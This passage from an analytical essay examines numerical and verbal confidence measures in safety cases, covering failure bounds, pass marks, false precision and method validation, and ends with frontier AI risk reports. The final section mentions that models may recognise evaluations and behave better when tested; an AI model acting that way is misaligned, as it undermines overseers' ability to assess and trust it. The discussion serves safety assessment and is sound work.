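With 99% confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, the upper bound on the probability of failure is 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001 = 0.01099, or about 1 in 91. With 99.9% confidence, it is about 1 in 500. At 99% confidence, adding a 50% belief that the system is perfect at first lowers the bound only from 1 in 91 to 1 in 95, because most of the bound comes from the 1% doubt.

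The formula also works backwards. If the next demand must have a failure probability of no more than 1 in 1,000, the assessor needs one of these combinations, or something between them:

| Claim about the failure probability | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 100% |
| Below 1 in 2,000 | 99.95% |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 99.91% |
| Exactly zero | 99.9% |

Making the claim ten times as strong as a requirement of 1 in 1,000 allows only 0.09% doubt. Bishop and colleagues recall that at Sizewell B, reasonable confidence in 1 in 10,000 seemed to make 1 in 1,000 safe to assume. Without other information, that reasoning requires at least 99.91% confidence in the 1 in 10,000 figure. For a requirement of 1 in 100,000, confidence would have to exceed 99.999%. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever express so much confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they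 did.

The bound is so high because it assumes that a system that misses its target fails every time. An assessor who can rule that out gets a much lower bound. If the failure probability is certainly no worse than 1 in 10, 99% confidence that it is no worse than 1 in 1,000 gives a worst case of about 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 91. Bloomfield and colleagues mention this possibility but warn that such a limit is harder to defend.

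Strigini (2025) uses the same idea to explain why regulators like to see evidence that looks superfluous. A proof that accidents are extremely rare could be wrong, so a weaker argument for a less demanding limit is still useful because it limits the risk at the start of operation. This benefit shrinks as the system operates safely, since that experience also rules out very high failure probabilities. After ten successful demands, the worst case is already a system that fails about 1 time in 11, so a limit of 1 in 10 no longer helps.

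### How a pass mark reverses decisions

A confidence figure can vary continuously, but a decision to release a system is usually yes or no. With a pass mark of 95%, a fall from 95.1% to 94.9% reverses the decision while hardly changing the risk. Any pass mark has this effect, even a well-chosen one, but it becomes a problem when the uncertainty in the figure is larger than its distance from the pass mark.

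Suppose repeated assessments of the same safety case average 92%, with a bell-shaped spread and a standard deviation of 3 points. If the pass mark is 90%, about one assessment in four will reject the system. Whether a single assessment gives 91% or 89% then depends mostly on who did it. Changes in the argument's layout can matter even more. In an earlier example, splitting one subclaim into ten raised the average by 18 points, enough to pass without any new evidence.

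The choice of pass mark needs a reason too. For the plant, suppose the total risk must not exceed 1 in 100,000 and is 1 in a million if the argument is right. The necessary confidence then depends on the risk if the argument is wrong:

| Risk if the argument is wrong | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.991% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90.9% |

A general pass mark such as 95% would be too strict for the last plant and far too lenient for the first. Barrett and colleagues also warn that 95% may easily be too low for a high-risk safety case. Most of the methods that Graydon and Holloway reviewed don't explain how a figure should lead to a decision, so a reader can't tell whether 80% confidence is too little, just enough or plenty.

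A pass mark also gives developers a reason to look for a higher figure. They can weaken the top-level claim, split the best-supported subclaims or describe necessary conditions as alternative lines of argument. The figure can rise even if the team believes every input. Suppose a team draws the argument in five defensible ways and the figures vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. If it submits the version with the highest figure, it gains about 3.5 points on average.

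Developers have less room for this if they agree with the reviewer on the wording of the claim, the combining rules and the pass mark before the results come in. A reviewer can also redraw the argument independently and recalculate the figure. If a reasonable redrawing would reverse the decision, the reviewer can't rely on the figure and has to examine the point on which the two versions differ.

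### What decimal places suggest

Software makes false precision easy. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a program can combine estimates of "about 80%", "about 85%" and "about 70%" into a distribution with a mean of 73.3662625%, when "about 75%" would be more honest. Even this may be too precise. If a claim needs three independent subclaims with these confidence levels, multiplying the levels gives 47.6%. If each estimate could be off by 5 percentage points either way, the product could be anything from 39% to 57%.

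Rounding a confidence figure to a whole percentage can hide a large difference in risk when the figure is near 100%. Both 99.6% and 99.95% round to 100%, but the first leaves eight times as much doubt. It is better to round the doubt to one significant figure, for example "about 0.5%", and give a range with it.

Hobbs and colleagues avoid the problem by treating confidence levels as starting points and reporting ratios, such as how far confidence falls if one reviewer's approvals are unreliable. This works well for finding weak points when confidence is moderate. When confidence is close to certainty, the ratio should compare levels of doubt instead, because confidence barely changes.

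### What the figures are good for

Graydon and Holloway oppose using these methods to approve critical systems until direct evidence shows that they work, and they find the usual substitutes too weak. Some supporters cite the established theory behind their method, but a sound theory doesn't guarantee good inputs or a suitable model. One group listed desirable mathematical properties of its combining rule, and Graydon and Holloway answered that rules that give different results share these properties. The group also surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation. Thirteen agreed that the method would lead to more accurate assessments of evidence and eight were neutral, but the experts had no data on its accuracy, and some may have wanted to please the researchers.

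A supporter could also argue that regulators have to judge confidence somehow, so an imperfect number is better than nothing. Graydon and Holloway reply that a number can be worse than a verbal judgement of the same quality, because readers trust it more.

Bloomfield and Rushby cite a disaster on each side of the argument over whether to express confidence in words or numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the phrase "fair chance" hid disagreement because people understood it differently, and this contributed to a major strategic failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, engineers had serious and well-founded concerns about seals in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that understated the uncertainty.

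Bloomfield and Rushby propose using confidence figures to compare arguments, to decide where more work is worthwhile and to set graduated levels of assurance. Many standards already have such levels. For example, requirements are stricter for aircraft software whose failure could be catastrophic than for software whose failure would be a nuisance. Bloomfield and Rushby would require a sound argument at every level but accept less evidence and rigour where the risk is lower, and a confidence estimate could help justify the difference.

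These uses need different degrees of accuracy. When engineers compare two versions of the same argument, many errors affect both versions equally and largely cancel. Errors cancel less when the arguments are different, and even the ranking can depend on the rule used to combine confidence figures. Suppose a claim needs three independent subclaims, and one argument supports them with 99%, 99% and 60% confidence, while another gives 85% for each. The first argument ranks higher if the figures are averaged (86% to 85%), but the second ranks higher if they are multiplied (61% to 59%), which is the right rule here.

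Setting different confidence levels for different systems is the most demanding use of confidence figures. Anyone who decides that 95% confidence is enough for one system but 99.9% is necessary for another has to know that the figures are roughly accurate. These levels are also pass marks, so they have the same problems near the boundary. They are easier to defend if developers use them to plan the work and reviewers still judge the finished argument separately.

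British safety law already expects risks to be as low as reasonably practicable. Bloomfield and colleagues would add that confidence should be as high as reasonably practicable, a principle they favour that doesn't need a fixed pass mark. A developer would then have to explain why a further check isn't worth its cost, and would need a confidence figure only to estimate roughly how much doubt the check would remove. However, the principle doesn't determine whether a system is safe enough once all the affordable checks are done.

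### Words instead of numbers

If the numbers look too precise, a coarser scale seems an obvious remedy. Diemert's method Certus already expresses confidence in words, and its procedure includes setting the criteria for deployment before assessing the evidence. *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) uses an even coarser scale, with only the values "true", "false" and "uncertain".

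In their method, a claim counts as true or false only if strong knowledge supports that judgement. The evidence must point consistently in one direction, have an uncontroversial interpretation, and come from a trustworthy source and a sound method. If any of these conditions fails, the claim is uncertain, unless someone can control whether it holds and so treat it as an assumption. When a parent claim needs all its subclaims and none is false, a single uncertain subclaim makes the parent uncertain.

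The method treats a parent claim as uncertain if a sideclaim is false or uncertain, regardless of the subclaims. Multiplying by confidence in the sideclaim instead treats the parent claim as certainly false.

Hafver and colleagues illustrate the method with a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. The claim is that it detects cracks as well as experts do when they inspect a structure up close. In tests, it matched experts who looked at the same photographs, but nobody knows whether experts would find more cracks on site. This doubt alone makes the top-level claim uncertain, so engineers can see exactly what to investigate. Given a percentage instead, they might have missed the doubt because the test results were good. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tried the method on real cases.

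Coarse scales concentrate sensitivity at the boundaries between bands rather than removing it. On a scale with five bands of 20 percentage points, a fall of 4 points usually leaves the rating unchanged, but in about one case in five it crosses a boundary and lowers the rating by a whole band. Averaged over all starting points within the bands, the rating falls by the same 4 points as the original figure.

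Confidence figures in the same band of Denney, Pai and Habli's scale can correspond to very different levels of risk. The scale rates both 80% and 99.9% confidence as "very high", but for the plant with risks of 1 in a million and 1 in 100, total risk is about 180 times as high at 80% confidence as at 99.9%.

The three-valued scale can also miss accumulated doubt. If an argument needs 100 independent claims and reviewers are 99% confident in each, they might reasonably mark all of them true. The method then marks the top-level claim true, although the probability that all 100 claims are true is only 37%. The result can also be extremely sensitive to judgements near the boundary between true and uncertain. If two reviewers disagree about whether one test set is large enough, the top-level claim may be true for one and uncertain for the other. A developer can also turn an awkward doubt into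 an assumption, so reviewers need to check that the developer really controls what is assumed.

Hafver and colleagues mention a numerical version of their method that gives a parent claim 50% confidence when its sideclaim fails. They advise against using it because it would suggest more precision than the knowledge supports. Without numbers, however, the method can't show which of several uncertainties matters most. They answer that an argument with any remaining uncertainty needs more work anyway.

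A system's safety integrity level can be misleading. Under the IEC 61508 standard, a level 2 system has a probability of failure on demand between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and a level 1 system has one between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Bloomfield and colleagues consider an assessor who thinks the most likely value is 0.003, which is well within level 2. The true value can be much higher than 0.003 but at most 0.003 lower, so uncertainty raises the average. In their model, if confidence that the system meets level 2 is below about 67%, the average failure probability is in the level 1 range.

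Bloomfield and colleagues also asked 12 experts to judge a safety function from a nuclear research project. Three were sceptical and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it met level 2, but their judgements implied an average failure probability of 0.01, which is on the boundary with level 1. The researchers suggest claiming one level below the most likely one, and perhaps two below if the case mainly shows that engineers followed the required process.

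Verbal answers can also be accurate but irrelevant. In one method that Graydon and Holloway examined, assessors answer whether there is information on the competence of the people who compiled a list of hazards. Graydon and Holloway imagine that the list was compiled by two engineers with a long and well-documented history of incompetence. An assessor can truthfully answer "absolutely", because the information exists, and the list then receives a very high rating.

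### Testing whether a method works

Graydon and Holloway propose three tests of a confidence method, and so far the evidence on each is thin.

In the first test, several assessors apply the method to the same argument to see whether they get similar results. The students in Cyra and Górski's experiment typically changed their judgements by about one level when they repeated them, and different people are likely to vary more. Discussion may not remove these differences, since the 12 experts remained split into two groups even after they had seen and discussed the same information. However, they were judging a failure probability directly, not applying a method to an argument. The panel of language models run by Barrett and colleagues gave fairly repeatable answers, but its members were not independent assessors. Agreement wouldn't be enough in any case because, as Graydon and Holloway point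 out, a method that always reports medium confidence is perfectly repeatable.

The second test, proposed earlier, would compare acceptable arguments that different people write for the same system. None of the papers that Graydon and Holloway reviewed in 2016 reported such an experiment, and Diemert's tests on invented arguments are not a substitute. Graydon and Holloway's own argument variants, which divide the hazards differently, come closest. The full test would be fairly cheap if a dozen engineers each wrote an argument from the same design documents and test results. Independent reviewers would discard the unacceptable arguments before anyone calculated a figure.

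The last test is whether systems with higher confidence figures have fewer accidents. This is the most important test and the hardest to carry out, because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential. If a method correctly gives 99% confidence to independent claims, so that each has a 1% chance of being false, it would take 299 claims to have a 95% chance of finding one that is false. At 99.9% confidence, it would take 2,995. A false claim may also go unnoticed for years, because a system can have a dangerous fault that nothing has triggered yet.

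Even a clear correlation would not show that the confidence figures were accurate. A method could rank systems correctly and still report 99% where 90% was justified, which would be good enough for setting priorities but not for applying a pass mark. Subclaims can be checked sooner, because people eventually learn whether many of them were true. For example, a calibration check can show whether test equipment was accurate, and a later audit can show whether the list of hazards was missing anything. If a company recorded its confidence in hundreds of such subclaims, it could find out within a few years whether its assessors were overconfident. This would test the figures assigned to the subclaims, but not the rules for combining them.

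### Frontier AI in 2026

Feakins and colleagues, writing about frontier AI, warn against "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. A numerical pass mark could encourage this if developers treated reaching it as the goal.

Anthropic's current approach relies on judgement. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi describes a policy built on flexibility and a "strong argument", with risk reports every three to six months. Because Anthropic can change the policy at any time, thezvi concludes that it depends mainly on trust.

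Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) sets out a structured argument about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It states its main claims in words rather than numbers. For example, it describes strong hidden capabilities as "unlikely" and catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment as "likely to be mitigated". The report also updates thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons, but these thresholds concern what models can do, not how confident Anthropic must be that the models are safe.

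The verbal claims still have to be combined somehow. One claim is that severe misalignment which pervades a model's behaviour, and which Anthropic doesn't know about, is "very unlikely". Four subclaims support it:

- Experience with earlier models suggests that it is "unlikely".
- Experience with deliberately adversarial training suggests that it is "somewhat unlikely".
- It is "somewhat unlikely" that the training of the current models produced it.
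- It is "unlikely" given the assessment of the models' alignment.

So four weaker judgements support a stronger one, which is reasonable if they are separate lines of argument. How much stronger depends on how far their doubts overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that "unlikely" means 15% and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%. Multiplying the four doubts gives 0.2%. If the doubts overlap completely, the result is 15%, which few people would call "very unlikely".

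One plausible source of overlap is that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, which it lists as a limitation. If models behave better when they recognise an evaluation, this could weaken both the alignment assessment of the current models and the conclusions drawn from earlier ones. The argument also claims that the "threat modeling is sufficient", which has the same role as a sideclaim that a list of hazards is complete. If this claim is false, the risk may come from a pathway that none of the other claims cover.
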